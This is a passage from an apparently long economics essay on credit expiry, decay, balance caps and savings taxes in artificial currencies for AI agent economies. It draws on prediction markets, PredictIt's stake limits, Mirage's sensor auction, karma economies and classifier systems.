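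Even clear evidence that subscribers rush to use their quota before it expires would only partly show how forced spending affects prices. Subscribers pay a fixed fee and can't resell their quota, so the extra use adds to server load but doesn't raise the price. The provider might still mistake that load for genuine demand and build too much capacity.

### When the thing claimed is perishable

Expiry makes more sense for computing than for most goods, because nobody can store an unused hour of machine time. If a chip would otherwise sit idle, even a low-value job is worth running as long as its value exceeds the cost of electricity and wear. Imbue's engineer may have wasted nothing by using quota that was about to lapse, if the servers had spare capacity.

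Expiry also prevents agents from claiming many weeks of saved hours at once. Suppose one credit buys one hour of computing, and two agents each receive 50 credits a week from an operator that can supply 100 hours a week. If both save for ten weeks and then spend everything in the same week, they will claim 1,000 hours. The operator would have to refuse most of the claims or keep a lot of spare capacity. With weekly expiry, the agents can never claim more than 100 hours in a week.

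AI companies limit use for similar reasons. Woolf (2026), in *What's the deal with all the random weekly quota resets for agents*, explains that five-hour quotas spread out the load on servers and that weekly quotas stop subscribers from using a month's allowance in a single day. Weekly quotas also stop subscribers from doing that and then cancelling, a commercial reason unrelated to perishable hours.

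Lee and colleagues point out that platforms earn revenue from rights that customers never use. Some of that revenue may come back to customers as lower prices, since a company can sell larger quotas if it expects people to leave part of them unused. If subscribers now use 60% of their quota, agents that used all of it would increase the load by two-thirds. The company would then have to add capacity, raise prices or shrink the quotas.

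Credits don't need to expire just because unused computing hours do, as long as prices can move. In the two-agent market, unused hours were lost every week, and credits that didn't expire still produced the best result. An agent that arrives with ten weeks of savings can't take more than the 100 hours available. It can only bid up the price, which prompts agents with less urgent work to wait. The strong case for expiry therefore applies when an operator promises a fixed amount of computing for each credit.

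Lower prices at quiet times can also fill idle machines. Gupta found one company in the sample, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, that charged less in off-peak hours. Midjourney offers a "Relax" mode that doesn't count against the customer's quota. Both approaches give people a reason to run low-value jobs without rushing them to use up an allowance.

The price of a tradable claim that expires can collapse as the deadline approaches. This happened in 2007 to European emission allowances, which holders could not bank for the next trading period. A near-zero price for expiring computing hours is accurate if there are more hours than anyone can use this week, but it is misleading if people use it to estimate what computing will be worth next month.

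### When decay pays for storage

Decay can also reflect a real cost. In the currency that Lin and Lin propose, each token is a claim on metal in a vault, and the weight of metal it represents falls a little every day to pay for storage. The storage cost therefore determines the decay rate, whereas they argue that Gesell's tax had no theoretical basis for its rate.

Lin and Lin (2016), in *A New Currency of the Future*, give a formula for an earlier version of the idea. If a buyer pays any delivery charges separately, the share of the metal that remains after one day is:

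1 − (daily storage cost ÷ price of the metal)

In the copper example, a certificate's claim on the metal shrinks by 0.004% a day. With copper at $5,000 a ton, that would pay for storage at 20 cents per ton per day. A certificate for 1,000 kg would represent about 985.5 kg after a year, a loss of roughly 1.5%. The example for steel, which is worth less per ton, uses a rate of about 2% a year. These figures are illustrative rather than measured warehouse costs.

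A charge like this makes savers pay a cost that their saving causes, so it does not distort the choice between saving and spending. An owner who sells copper early to avoid the charge frees space in the warehouse. Without the charge, someone else has to pay for the storage. Lin and Lin cite the *jiaozi*, a paper claim on metal coins used in Sichuan about a thousand years ago, whose holders paid a one-off fee of 3% when they redeemed it. At the copper rate above, that fee would cover only about two years of storage. Lin and Lin argue that issuers with such fees ended up lending the metal, which left some paper claims with nothing behind them.

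An issuer of metal-backed tokens could charge holders a separate storage fee, much as a warehouse charges rent, so a token without decay doesn't have to eventually fail or turn into ordinary credit money. Decay is just a convenient way to collect that fee, especially from tokens that change hands many times a day.

This argument gives little support to decay in an agent economy. Credits are entries in a database, so storing a large balance costs an operator no more than storing a small one. Over a year, decay of 5% a month takes about 30 times as much as the charge in the copper example, though the operator has no comparable cost to cover.

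Backing credits with computing would make little difference here. An operator that owes an hour of computing next year has nothing to store until then, as it would with copper. It must still ensure that a machine is free when the holder redeems the credit, and a small charge on old credits could pay for that reserve. Lin and Lin also note that tokens tied to computing power lose value as hardware improves. If a credit buys an hour on a particular kind of chip, its holder already bears that loss, and adding decay to the balance would push agents to spend sooner than the real costs of waiting justify.

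## How caps weaken the influence of well-informed traders

A firm deciding whether to add computing capacity needs to know how likely a shortage is, and the agents it trades with may have useful evidence. A prediction market lets them bet on a shortage, and the price of the bet combines their opinions into one figure. The standard contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 53 cents suggests a probability of about 53%.

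Traders with good judgement tend to win, which gives them more money to bet and more influence on later prices. A balance cap limits that influence by stopping the best forecasters from growing richer. The evidence comes from theory, a simulation and human markets that limited stakes, since there seems to be no study of AI agents betting in a capped currency.

### Wealth as a market's memory

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, study traders who follow the Kelly criterion, a rule for betting the fraction of one's wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. If a trader believes the probability is p and the price is m, it stakes this fraction on the event when p is higher than m:

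(p − m)/(1 − m)

When p is lower, it stakes (m − p)/m against the event. If everyone bets this way, the two sides balance when the price equals the average belief, weighted by each trader's share of total wealth (w):

price = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Suppose ten agents bet every day on whether there will be a computing shortage the next day. Each starts with 10 of the 100 credits. One agent correctly puts the chance at 80%, and the other nine put it at 50%. The price starts at 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 50% = 53%.

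The well-informed agent stakes about 5.7 credits, and each of the others stakes about 0.6 against it. If there is a shortage, the well-informed agent ends the day with 15.1 credits and the price rises to 54.5%. If there isn't, it has 4.3 credits left and the price falls to 51.3%.

Beygelzimer and colleagues show that these transfers follow Bayes' law, the standard rule for updating beliefs on new evidence. A statistician who starts out 10% confident that the well-informed agent is right should be 15.1% confident after one shortage, which equals the agent's new share of the credits. The market price equals the statistician's forecast, even though none of the agents has changed its beliefs.

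In one simulation, 100 traders began with equal wealth and fixed beliefs about the probability of an event, set at random between 0 and 1. Over 150 rounds, the price closely followed the share of rounds in which the event had happened. Since the traders' beliefs never changed, the price adjusted only because money moved between them.

They also prove that, whatever the outcomes, the market's total log loss can exceed that of any one trader by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's starting share of wealth. Log loss is ln(1/q) when a forecast gave probability q to what happened. For the well-informed agent, this limit is ln(10), or about 2.3, however many times the agents bet.

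### What a cap does to the price

Now suppose no agent may hold more than 20 credits, and the operator shares any excess among the other nine. The well-informed agent can never have more than a fifth of the wealth, so the price can't rise above 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50% = 56%. Two shortages in a row take the agent to the cap. The guarantee also fails, because if shortages happen on four days in five, the market's extra loss passes 2.3 within 20 days and keeps growing.

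A firm that relied on this price would make worse decisions. If extra capacity costs 7 credits a day and earns 10 on days with a shortage, it is worth adding whenever the chance of a shortage is above 70%. At a price of 56%, the firm would not add the capacity and would miss out on an average profit of 1 credit a day.

Even 56% may be too high. An agent at the cap cannot keep its winnings but still bears its losses, so it has no reason to bet unless it can spend some credits before the payout arrives. If it stops betting, the price goes back to 50%.

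A cap mainly keeps prices from reflecting knowledge that only one or two agents have. It does much less harm when several agents know the same thing. If five of the ten agents put the chance at 80%, they can hold all 100 credits between them without any one exceeding the cap, and the price can approach 80%.

The cap's effect also depends on whether the other agents recognise how little they know. Traders often stake only part of what the Kelly criterion recommends, and Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to giving some weight to the market price. If the nine poorly informed agents staked a fifth of the full Kelly amount, the highest price under the cap would be 67%. They could also use the record of shortages to revise their beliefs, or buy a forecast from the well-informed agent. If the event is public and repeats every day, most agents would soon do so. Letting wealth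 shift towards accurate traders matters more when each event is new and a trader's general skill is hard for others to judge.

A cap has some justification when wealth comes from a rich principal rather than from good forecasts. If the well-informed agent started with only 1 credit and the others had 99, it would typically need about 24 bets to gain half the credits, compared with 11 if it started with 10. But this is only a delay, while a cap's limit on the price is permanent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest equal starting budgets, which would avoid most of the delay without stopping anyone from growing richer later.

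### Decay and forgetting

Decay without reissue doesn't weaken this kind of learning. If every balance shrinks by 5%, each agent keeps the same share of the total, so the price doesn't change.

Equal reissue changes the shares because it moves credits from agents with above-average balances to the rest. The table compares the rules over a repeating five-day cycle, with shortages on the first four days and none on the fifth.

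| Days so far | No limit, or decay without reissue | Decay of 5% a day, reissued equally | Cap of 20 credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| 5 | 57% | 56% | 53% |
| 10 | 63% | 59% | 53% |
| 20 | 75% | 65% | 53% |
| 30 | 79% | 68% | 53% |

Every row after the first shows the price just after a day without a shortage, when it is at its lowest. Between those days, the price under the cap climbs back to 56%. With equal reissue, the price eventually moves between about 68% and 75%, so it comes to reflect most of what the best agent knows but keeps losing some of that information.

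Decay with reissue can help when conditions change. Suppose the agents have been betting for 100 days when new machines cut the chance of a shortage to 50%. The nine agents who were wrong are now right, but without reissue they have almost no credits. If shortages now come every other day, the agent that still expects an 80% chance takes 78 days to fall to half of the total wealth. If the change had come after 50 days, it would take 34 days. With 5% daily decay and equal reissue, it takes two days in either case, because the nine always had enough credits to bet.

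The effect of decay depends on how much of a balance is lost between bets. If an operator removed 5% a month from the balances of agents that bet a thousand times a month, they would lose only about 0.005% between bets, which would barely affect the price. Much more is lost between bets on rare events. An agent that made a fortune on one election would, after four years at 5% a month, have less than a tenth of its lead for the next. Expiring credits can remove the lead entirely, since winnings that lapse before the next bet have no influence on it.

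One simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues showed an effect similar to decay, though they did not study decay itself. When traders staked only a fifth of the Kelly amount, wealth stayed more evenly spread and the price reflected recent outcomes more than old ones. The price closely matched an average of past outcomes in which each outcome lost 4% of its weight every round. Because the true probability never changed, giving old outcomes less weight only made the price more volatile.

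### What a price reveals when budgets are limited

Kelly traders bet more when they disagree more with the price. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2004) instead considers traders who put a fixed budget, unrelated to their beliefs, entirely on whichever side they think is underpriced. A cap pushes a market towards this situation because it stops good forecasters from holding much more than anyone else.

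Two contracts, one that pays $1 if an event happens and one that pays $1 if it doesn't, together cost $1. If the first contract's price is m, its buyers supply a fraction m of the money. If budgets are equal, they also make up a fraction m of the traders. So the price equals the share of traders who believe the event's probability is higher than the price.

This says surprisingly little about what traders believe on average. The average is lowest if the traders above m are only just above it and everyone else is at zero, which gives m × m. It is highest if those above m are certain and everyone else is just below m, which gives m + (1 − m) × m. The average belief therefore lies between:

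m² and 2m − m²

In October 2002, a contract that paid if Saddam Hussein lost power by June 2003 traded at 75 cents. Under Manski's assumptions, three-quarters of traders thought the chance was above 75%, but the average belief among all traders could have been anywhere from 56% to 94%. At a price of 50 cents, the range would be 25% to 75%.

Traders like these would leave the price in the ten-agent market at 50%, because the nine agents who believe 50% would take either side at that price. The well-informed agent could push the price higher only with more than 50 credits, which a 20-credit cap rules out.

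In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006), a reply to Manski, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that prices are usually close to traders' average belief in a broad class of models. That makes prices more useful than Manski's bounds suggest, but a cap is still a problem. In the ten-agent market, the average belief is 53% and the right answer is 80%. Manski points out that when budgets and beliefs are related, the bounds apply to the average belief weighted by money. This weighted average is the better forecast if the money has gone to the traders with the best records.

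### PredictIt's limits

PredictIt, a market for bets on political events, for years let each trader invest at most $850 in one contract and let at most 5,000 people trade each contract. Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand operated it for American traders under a 2014 letter from staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator of futures markets. A trader could still hold a large total balance across many contracts. But the limit on stakes restricted influence in much the same way as a balance cap, because a trader who had been right for years could still bet only $850 on the next forecast.

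Together, the two limits capped the total invested in a contract at $4.25 million. In 2024, by contrast, one trader on Polymarket, an offshore exchange, reportedly built a position of more than $30 million on Donald Trump winning the presidency.

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) compared forecasts of that election over the last month of the campaign. It used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A lower score is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

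| Forecaster | Average probability of a Trump win | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Four betting venues without PredictIt's limits | 57–60% | 0.166–0.185 |
| PredictIt | 53% | 0.219 |
| Three models based on polls | 50–51% | 0.241–0.252 |

Crane and Strumpf argue that the $850 limit kept traders motivated by profit from holding enough of the market to set the price. But these scores come from a single outcome, and if Trump had lost, the same probabilities would have put PredictIt ahead of all four other venues. The gap was also much smaller in the other races PredictIt covered. In Georgia and Wisconsin it scored 0.193, against 0.182 for Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, on the same days. In two Senate races it scored 0.119, against Kalshi's 0.117.

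Data on individual traders give the argument some support. In PredictIt's 2016 presidential market, registered Republicans placed 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats 36%. On Kalshi in 2024, traders who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the politics of their home areas had no clear relation to which side they bought. If heavy traders ignore their politics, a low limit gives more weight to those who are swayed by theirs. The comparison is rough because it covers only 239 registered Democrats and Republicans on PredictIt, and because Crane and Strumpf knew the Kalshi traders' home areas but not their parties.

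Other evidence favours PredictIt. In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang analysed more than 2,500 markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. They found that 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted outcomes better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, according to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets*. These results count against the idea that low limits ruin a market. They don't show that low limits improve accuracy, because the exchanges offered different contracts and some events are much easier to predict than others. The record of the Iowa Electronic Markets, a university project with a limit of $500 per trader, is further evidence that low limits don't ruin a market. Crane and Strumpf say it has matched or beaten major polling averages.

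Limits can also reduce the effect of bad trades on prices. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) cites earlier work showing that traders with enough money can keep a price away from what the evidence supports for some time. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) links large political trades on Kalshi to prices that stay too close to 50%. It suggests position limits might help but doesn't recommend them, because large trades may also carry information.

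### Separating the limits from fees and the law

PredictIt takes 10% of traders' profits (James, 2025, *‘Cadillac’ PredictIt Rejoins Prediction Market Fray, Promises New Markets*). This fee can cause mispricing even without a limit on stakes.

In the last month of the 2024 race, a Trump contract cost an average of about 53 cents on PredictIt, and a bet against him cost about 43 cents on Kalshi. Buying both would have cost 96 cents and paid $1 whoever won, a gain of 4 cents before fees. But if Trump won, PredictIt's fee would have been 4.7 cents, so the fee alone could have kept the two markets' prices apart.

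On Polymarket, a bet against Trump cost about 40.5 cents. A trader who bought both this bet and the PredictIt contract would have gained 6.5 cents if Trump lost and 1.8 cents after the fee if he won. The limit mattered more here, because someone who invested the full $850 on PredictIt could have made only about $104 if Trump lost or $29 if he won. That is little reward for tying up money on two exchanges. Without the limit, a large trader could have repeated the deal until the gap narrowed. The real gains would have been even smaller, because Crane and Strumpf had adjusted PredictIt's prices to remove the effect of fees on the total cost of betting on both candidates.

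Crane and Strumpf cite earlier research on the 2020 election, which found that the fee and the limit together also kept prices below $1 for contracts that were almost certain to pay. A trader who followed a leading polling model would have made money on PredictIt only on those contracts. Where the result was in doubt, PredictIt was more accurate than the model.

Legal trouble is another possible reason for PredictIt's weaker performance in 2024. According to InGame, the regulator withdrew its permission in 2022 and ordered the site to close by February 2023, and only a temporary injunction kept it open. Traders may have stayed away because they feared the site would close suddenly.

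The dispute ended in July 2025. That month, a letter from CFTC staff removed the 5,000-trader limit and raised the stake limit to $3,500, the most an individual may give to a candidate's campaign for one election. PredictIt's lawyers had told the staff that academics believed the trader limit distorted the data, because new traders couldn't enter popular contracts, which then became hard to trade. The staff kept a limit on stakes so that the market would stay small. In September PredictIt registered as a full exchange, with plans to expand beyond politics. Any improvement since then could come from the higher stakes, the extra traders or the end of the legal threat.

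Trading volumes also differ enormously, but the comparison has the same problem. Kalshi's main presidential market drew more than $250 million in 2024, and Polymarket's drew about $3.6 billion. In 2016, the 962 traders in PredictIt's contest between Trump and Hillary Clinton bought 3.6 million shares, each worth at most $1. The PredictIt figure counts net purchases over a whole election cycle, while the others count every trade, and public interest in these markets grew between 2016 and 2024. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) puts the two larger exchanges' combined volume at $8.5 billion for the 2024 elections and $2.7 billion for 2026, so volume also depends heavily on the election.

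Kalshi could not offer election contracts until October 2024, about a month before the vote. Its rapid growth shows that many people wanted to bet legally on a larger scale, but it doesn't show how many had left PredictIt because of its limits. Well-informed traders had the most to gain from moving, since the limits restricted them most.

PredictIt may also have been more accurate than a capped market would be on its own, because its traders could see prices elsewhere. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) studied nine betting platforms during the 2024 race and estimated that Polymarket and the British exchange Betfair contributed nearly 85% of the new information in prices. A PredictIt trader could use those prices to decide how to bet $850. Traders in an agent economy that capped every participant and had no outside market in the same events would have no such prices to copy.

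## What operators of artificial currencies found

Computer scientists have long used artificial money to allocate shared machines, and some have taxed or limited savings. The users were people rather than AI agents, but the currencies were much like the one proposed for an agent economy. An operator issued the money, set the rules and ensured that it could be spent only within the system.

The closest case to decay is Mirage (Chun, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005), an auction system that an Intel laboratory in Berkeley, California, began running in December 2004. Researchers who wanted to test sensor networks bid for time on 148 wireless sensors, or nodes, mounted in the laboratory's ceiling. A user might bid 99 units of Mirage's currency for four hours on any 64 nodes during the next day.

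### Mirage's savings tax

Each research project had an account with a baseline balance, usually 1,000 units, though two of the laboratory's own projects had 2,000. When a project won an auction, its payment went back to all the accounts in fixed shares proportional to their baselines. Chun and colleagues call this profit sharing, and it is a form of reissue.

Projects could carry over unspent units, but they paid a savings tax on anything above their baseline. The operator shared out the tax the same way as the payments. If everyone stopped bidding, all balances would drift back to their baselines.

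Savings decayed quickly, by 5% every four hours, according to Ng (2011) in *Online Mechanism and Virtual Currency Design for Distributed Systems*. If a project with a baseline of 1,000 held 1,500 units and stopped bidding, it would have about 1,370 units after a day and 1,060 after a week, not counting its share of the payouts. A project could save for a busy few days, but hardly for a deadline next month.

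The designers taxed savings because they expected a few projects to account for most of the use. On PlanetLab, a worldwide network of machines that researchers share, a small fraction of users consumed most of the resources and many others were idle for long periods. Under profit sharing, idle projects collect money without spending any. Chun and colleagues feared that heavy users would end up with almost nothing in their accounts, even when few other people wanted the nodes.

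Mirage's own figures suggest how quickly idle projects could build up hoards without intending to. Eighteen projects registered in the first four months, and seven of them never used a node. If all 18 had joined at the start and those seven had standard accounts, the seven would have received 35 of every 100 units that anyone spent. Without a tax, the other 11 would have had 65% of their money left after spending it all once, and 12% after spending it all five times.

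Poorer bidders can still use idle nodes if prices fall. In quiet periods, one Mirage user often bid 1 unit regardless of how many node-hours the bid covered. Saved balances would matter more when an inactive project returned before a conference deadline and used its savings to outbid everyone else. Chun and colleagues thought users deserved a reward for leaving the nodes to others, but not a permanent one.

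### What the bids show

In those four months, users submitted 322 bids and Mirage allocated 312,148 node-hours, about three-quarters of what the network could supply. Bids varied roughly ten-thousandfold, from about 0.0003 to 3.43 units per node-hour. Four projects used more than 75% of the allocated time. In Ng's records, prices rose steeply before two conference deadlines.

When values vary this much, being able to save for the right day is very useful. AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues (2008), in *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments*, list a bid of 1,590 units for 97 nodes for 32 hours, made six days before one of those deadlines. An ordinary project could have afforded this only by saving well beyond its baseline. The tax would have cost it about 30 units every four hours, whereas a balance cap of 1,000 would have ruled out the bid altogether. (The bidder may have belonged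 to one of the two projects with a baseline of 2,000.)

One bidder in Mirage's auction beat a rival's bid for all 97 nodes by exploiting the way the auction chose winners. Mirage filled its schedule starting with the highest bids per node-hour. The bidder offered 130 units for 40 nodes for four hours, a higher rate than the rival's, which left too few nodes for anyone who wanted all 97. It then won the other 57 nodes with bids of 5 units and 1 unit. Such bids are a poor measure of what the nodes were worth to the bidder, so the sum of winning bids is an unreliable way to judge Mirage's rules.

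### Why the effect of the tax is unknown

Chun and colleagues did not compare Mirage with and without the savings tax. They wrote that the currency rules still needed tuning and evaluation over a longer period of real use. Six years later, Ng reported that the team had not properly collected the data needed to evaluate different tax rates.

Even with better data, AuYoung and colleagues might not have been able to compare the auctions with another system, such as first come, first served. They explain that they could not replay the recorded bids under different rules, because users would have made different choices. Users had also withdrawn some requests, repeated others and perhaps never submitted some at all. AuYoung and colleagues still think the auctions probably raised the total value of the experiments, because the bids varied so widely, but this reasoning supports auctions with or without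 a tax.

Mirage was still running in early 2008, so the tax evidently did not make it unusable. But even users who disliked the tax could get access to the nodes only through the auction.

AuYoung, Chun and colleagues (2007), in *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation*, say that a savings tax, used judiciously, eases the budget disparities that arise when a few users account for most of the demand. A tax that moves money from large accounts to smaller ones would almost inevitably do this, but that doesn't show whether the nodes then go to more valuable experiments.

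Ng's thesis also simulates similar auctions. The simulations leave out the savings tax because none of the agents were designed to hoard, but they test several ways of paying money back to users. Ten agents bid for computing time, each choosing among four bidding strategies. Ng then worked out which mix of strategies would be stable and how much of the total value of the agents' jobs the auctions would capture.

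| Agents' jobs | Equal payouts | More for steady bidders | More for active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar for all agents | 75% | 71% | 74% |
| Some agents have more jobs | 78% | 69% | 82% |
| Busier agents also have more valuable jobs | 83% | 81% | 90% |
| Urgent jobs are more valuable | 82% | 80% | 83% |

Rewarding steady bidders gave the worst result every time. Ng blames hoarding, because the rule gave most money to cautious agents that bid low and accumulated more than they could spend. Hoarding can't be the whole explanation, because the cautious strategy had disappeared from the stable mix, where about 70% of agents bid 10% more than recent prices. Those agents ignore how valuable a job is when they bid, which could easily explain the loss by itself.

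Paying more to active users worked well when the busiest agents had the most valuable jobs. In Mirage, a rule like this could have kept money away from idle projects without taxing anyone's savings. But Ng's version counted every job an agent submitted, even jobs that didn't win, so real agents could submit worthless jobs to collect larger payouts.

The simulations also show that value fell as the gap between payouts grew beyond five rounds, because what agents had spent sat idle in the operator's account and they ran out of money. Doubling the total amount of money made no difference, since agents bid in proportion to the money available under every strategy.

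Many of the same researchers ran a second market, Bellagio, which sold extra computing time on PlanetLab and also had a savings tax. It received only 23 bids, too few to show the tax's effects, and closed in the summer of 2005. PlanetLab already gave every user a free share of each machine, and Bellagio could only increase that share. AuYoung and colleagues say these free resources led to Bellagio's closure.

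### Credits that return to the spender

Another way to prevent hoarding is to give each user a fixed budget that refills itself, as Irwin, Chase and colleagues proposed in the 2005 workshop paper *Self-Recharging Virtual Currency*. When a user bids, the credits become unavailable and return to the same user after a fixed time. A user with a budget of 100 credits and a recharge time of one week can spend at most 100 in any week, even after spending nothing the week before.

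Ivan Sutherland's *A futures market in computer time* (1968) describes an auction for time on Harvard's PDP-1 computer. Users wrote bids for the next day's time on a public board and got their currency back after using the time. According to the abstract, the auction avoided the periodic swings in computer use that often came with monthly schemes. A budget that refills after each purchase has no common deadline, so users have no reason to rush at the end of the month.

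A self-recharging budget works like a balance cap with a guaranteed refill, and the recharge time determines how much harm the cap does. In the earlier market, two agents alternate between good and bad weeks. If each has 100 credits that recharge after a week, both will bid 100 every week, and the market will lose 45% of the value it could produce. If each has 200 credits that recharge after two weeks, an agent can bid all 200 in its good week, wait through the bad one and have the credits back for its next good week. All the hours then go to the agent that values them most. Each agent spends an average of 100 credits a week in both cases.

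Irwin and colleagues describe the same trade-off. With a short recharge time, users don't need to conserve credits, and the system resembles one that gives everyone a fixed share. Credits behave more like money when the recharge time is long, and users have to plan.

The proposal has two drawbacks for an agent economy. Losing bids tie up credits until they recharge, just as winning bids do, so an agent that narrowly misses an auction may have to sit out the next few. More seriously, the design separates consumers from producers, and producers can't spend the credits they earn. An agent therefore couldn't sell data to pay for its model calls. Brokers, who pass credits between consumers and producers, can't accumulate them or hold working capital. In the hotel example, the agent that gave way would have gained nothing it could spend later.

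Irwin and colleagues built a prototype of about 18,000 lines of code but presented no measurements of how the currency affected users.

### Currencies that let users save

In a karma economy, participants earn points by giving way. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022), in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, sum up the idea as "If I give in now, I will be rewarded in the future." Suppose two self-driving cars reach a junction together. Each bids some of its karma points, and the higher bidder goes first. Its bid goes either to the other car or into a pool that the operator shares out among everyone. Cars that are not in a hurry bid little and save points for when they are.

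Participants can carry over as much karma as they like, and the total in the system stays constant. The constant total allows the system to run indefinitely, according to *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024). *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) adds unequal access rights, which give some users a larger part of each payout, much as Mirage's shares did.

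The 2022 results come from a model in which agents choose their best bids. Elokda and colleagues compare karma with a coin toss and with an all-knowing allocator that always serves the more urgent agent. If one agent loses 10 by waiting and the other loses 1, the average loss is 5.5 with the coin toss and 1 with the all-knowing allocator. Karma performed nearly as well as the all-knowing allocator in a wide range of settings.

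Karma works best when agents care about the future. In the main example, a benefit at an agent's next encounter counts for 98% as much as the same benefit now, and one ten encounters away counts for 82%. If karma also decayed by 5% between encounters, and its value per point didn't change, a point saved for ten encounters would be worth only 49% as much as one used now. Karma does better than a coin toss because agents save it for urgent days, and with decay they would save less.

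Elokda and colleagues suggest redistributing karma, for example through a tax on balances, to remedy some of the problems that arise when agents differ. They also find that paying bids into the common pool can be more efficient and fairer than paying them to the other agent. Reissuing spent karma can therefore help a currency even without a tax on savings.

Karma has rarely been used outside research. In 2022, Elokda and colleagues knew of only one real system of this kind, which allocates donated food to food banks in the United States. Feeding America, the national network, introduced it in 2005. Each food bank receives an artificial currency, called shares, according to the need in its area, and bids for truckloads of food in daily auctions. The network redistributes spent shares overnight. Food banks can save unspent shares for later auctions, and small ones can bid on credit.

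Carry-over and credit let a small food bank bid for a load that cost more than its daily income. The economist Canice Prendergast, who helped design the system, estimated that it raised the value of the allocated food by about 21% compared with the old queue. Elokda and colleagues also note that food banks participated actively and that donations moved more freely than before.

The 21% gain comes from comparing an auction with a queue in which food banks had little choice about what they received. Nobody ran the same auction with a limit on savings, so we can't tell how much carry-over contributed to the gain. The food banks do show that a closed currency can work well without a tax like Mirage's. But they shared a charitable purpose, which may have made large hoards less of a threat than they would be among competing companies.

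### Taxes on rules inside learning programs

Some learning programs contain small economies. In the 1970s and 1980s, the computer scientist John Holland developed classifier systems, which learn which simple rules to rely on. A rule might make a simulated animal turn left when it sees a wall. Each rule has a number called its strength, which works like a bank balance. Rules that match the current situation bid a fraction of their strength, and the winner acts and pays its bid to the rule that acted before it. The last rule in a successful sequence receives the reward.

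Many classifier systems also take a small tax from every rule's strength at each step. Without the tax, a rule that never acts would keep its starting strength forever. The tax gradually removes useless rules, much as Mirage's tax works on idle accounts.

The tax creates a problem when a reward comes only after many steps. Suppose every rule bids a fraction b of its strength and pays a fraction t in tax each time it acts. Its strength settles at the level where the payment from the next rule covers both costs:

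(b + t) × strength = b × strength of the next rule

Each rule's strength is therefore b/(b + t) times that of the next. With no tax, the first rule in a chain ends up as strong as the last. The table shows the first rule's strength as a share of the last rule's when each rule bids 10%.

| Rules in the chain | No tax | 1% tax each time a rule acts | 0.1% tax at every step, with each rule acting once in 50 steps |
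|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 68% | 19% |
| 10 | 100% | 42% | 2% |
| 20 | 100% | 16% | Less than 0.1% |

With a 1% tax, the first of ten rules would lose to a rival that ended the task immediately for half the reward, so the program would learn to take the smaller reward.

A tax at every step is worse for rules that act rarely, because they keep paying it between actions. Decay likewise takes more from agents that hold credits through long gaps between jobs.

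These figures are calculations for an idealised chain. In practice, classifier systems have trouble with long chains even without a tax, because the reward moves back only one rule each time the program completes the sequence. A small tax can be useful, since it favours the shorter of two routes to the same reward.

Eric Baum took the opposite approach in the 1990s with a learning program named Hayek, after the economist. Its agents were small programs that bid for control of a task. The winner paid the previous owner, changed something, and either collected a reward or sold control to the next agent. Baum insisted on conserving money. It could enter only as a reward for work on the task, and otherwise had to pass in full from one agent to another. An agent could therefore make a lasting profit only by leaving the task in a state that was worth more to the next buyer.

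If the final agent earns 100, the one before it can sell control for up to 100, and so can every earlier agent in the chain. Baum tested Hayek on block-stacking puzzles, where it learned to solve more complex problems than earlier learning programs could. Hayek differed from classifier systems in many other ways, including how agents set their bids, so its success can't be attributed to the absence of a tax on strength.

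An operator that taxed balances and divided the proceeds equally among agents would keep the total amount of money constant, but it would still break the link Baum cared about between an agent's money and its usefulness. Agents would receive money just for existing, so a useless agent could survive on its share.

### When hoards starve a market

The case for a mild charge is strongest when the amount of money is fixed and prices can't fall. In the simplest market without a cap, a fifth of payments fail if agents hold four credits on average. If a few agents hoard half of the credits, the rest hold about two on average, and a third of payments fail.

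Evidence from a real market suggests that a shortage of money can prevent trades. Wong (2025), in *Money and Barter in the Field*, studied a Toronto community that swapped used goods on a platform with its own digital token. When the platform unexpectedly increased its token supply fivefold, the number of trades rose by around 57%. All the extra trades used tokens, while the amount of barter stayed the same.

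Wong's result supports the idea that money in circulation matters, but it doesn't show that taxing hoards would have had the same effect. The new tokens added to the money supply, and people could also redeem them at local shops. A tax with reissue only redistributes existing money and makes each token less attractive to hold.

Grassroots Economics supports a community currency in Kenya. Its *Currency Supply, Taxation and Redistribution* proposes a holding tax to discourage hoarding in such currencies, and suggests destroying some of the tax collected to keep the money supply stable.

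An operator could instead issue new credits to replace the hoarded ones, which would restore trade for a while. But if the hoarders later started spending, the money in circulation could be enough to cause the collapse that Kash and colleagues found in scrip systems. Decay with equal reissue avoids that risk by shrinking the hoards as it replaces the missing money. At 5% a month, the gap between an idle hoard and the average balance would halve in just over a year.

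Falling prices would undo much of the damage done by hoards or by a cap. Ng's simulated agents bid less when they had less money, and some of Mirage's users bid less in quiet periods. A charge on hoards is therefore most useful when the operator fixes the value of a credit.

The operator still has to decide which balances to treat as hoards. A project that forgot about its Mirage account and one that was saving for a conference deadline could have the same balance and pay the same tax. Exempting everything below a baseline protects an agent's working buffer, but it doesn't distinguish purposeful savings from idle ones.

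## When a loss becomes a reason to leave

A participant that loses credits to a balance limit won't necessarily take its business elsewhere. The argument that limits cause leaks has four premises:

- The limit imposes a loss.
- The participant bears that loss itself.
- An outside venue would avoid it.
- Moving there costs less than the loss.

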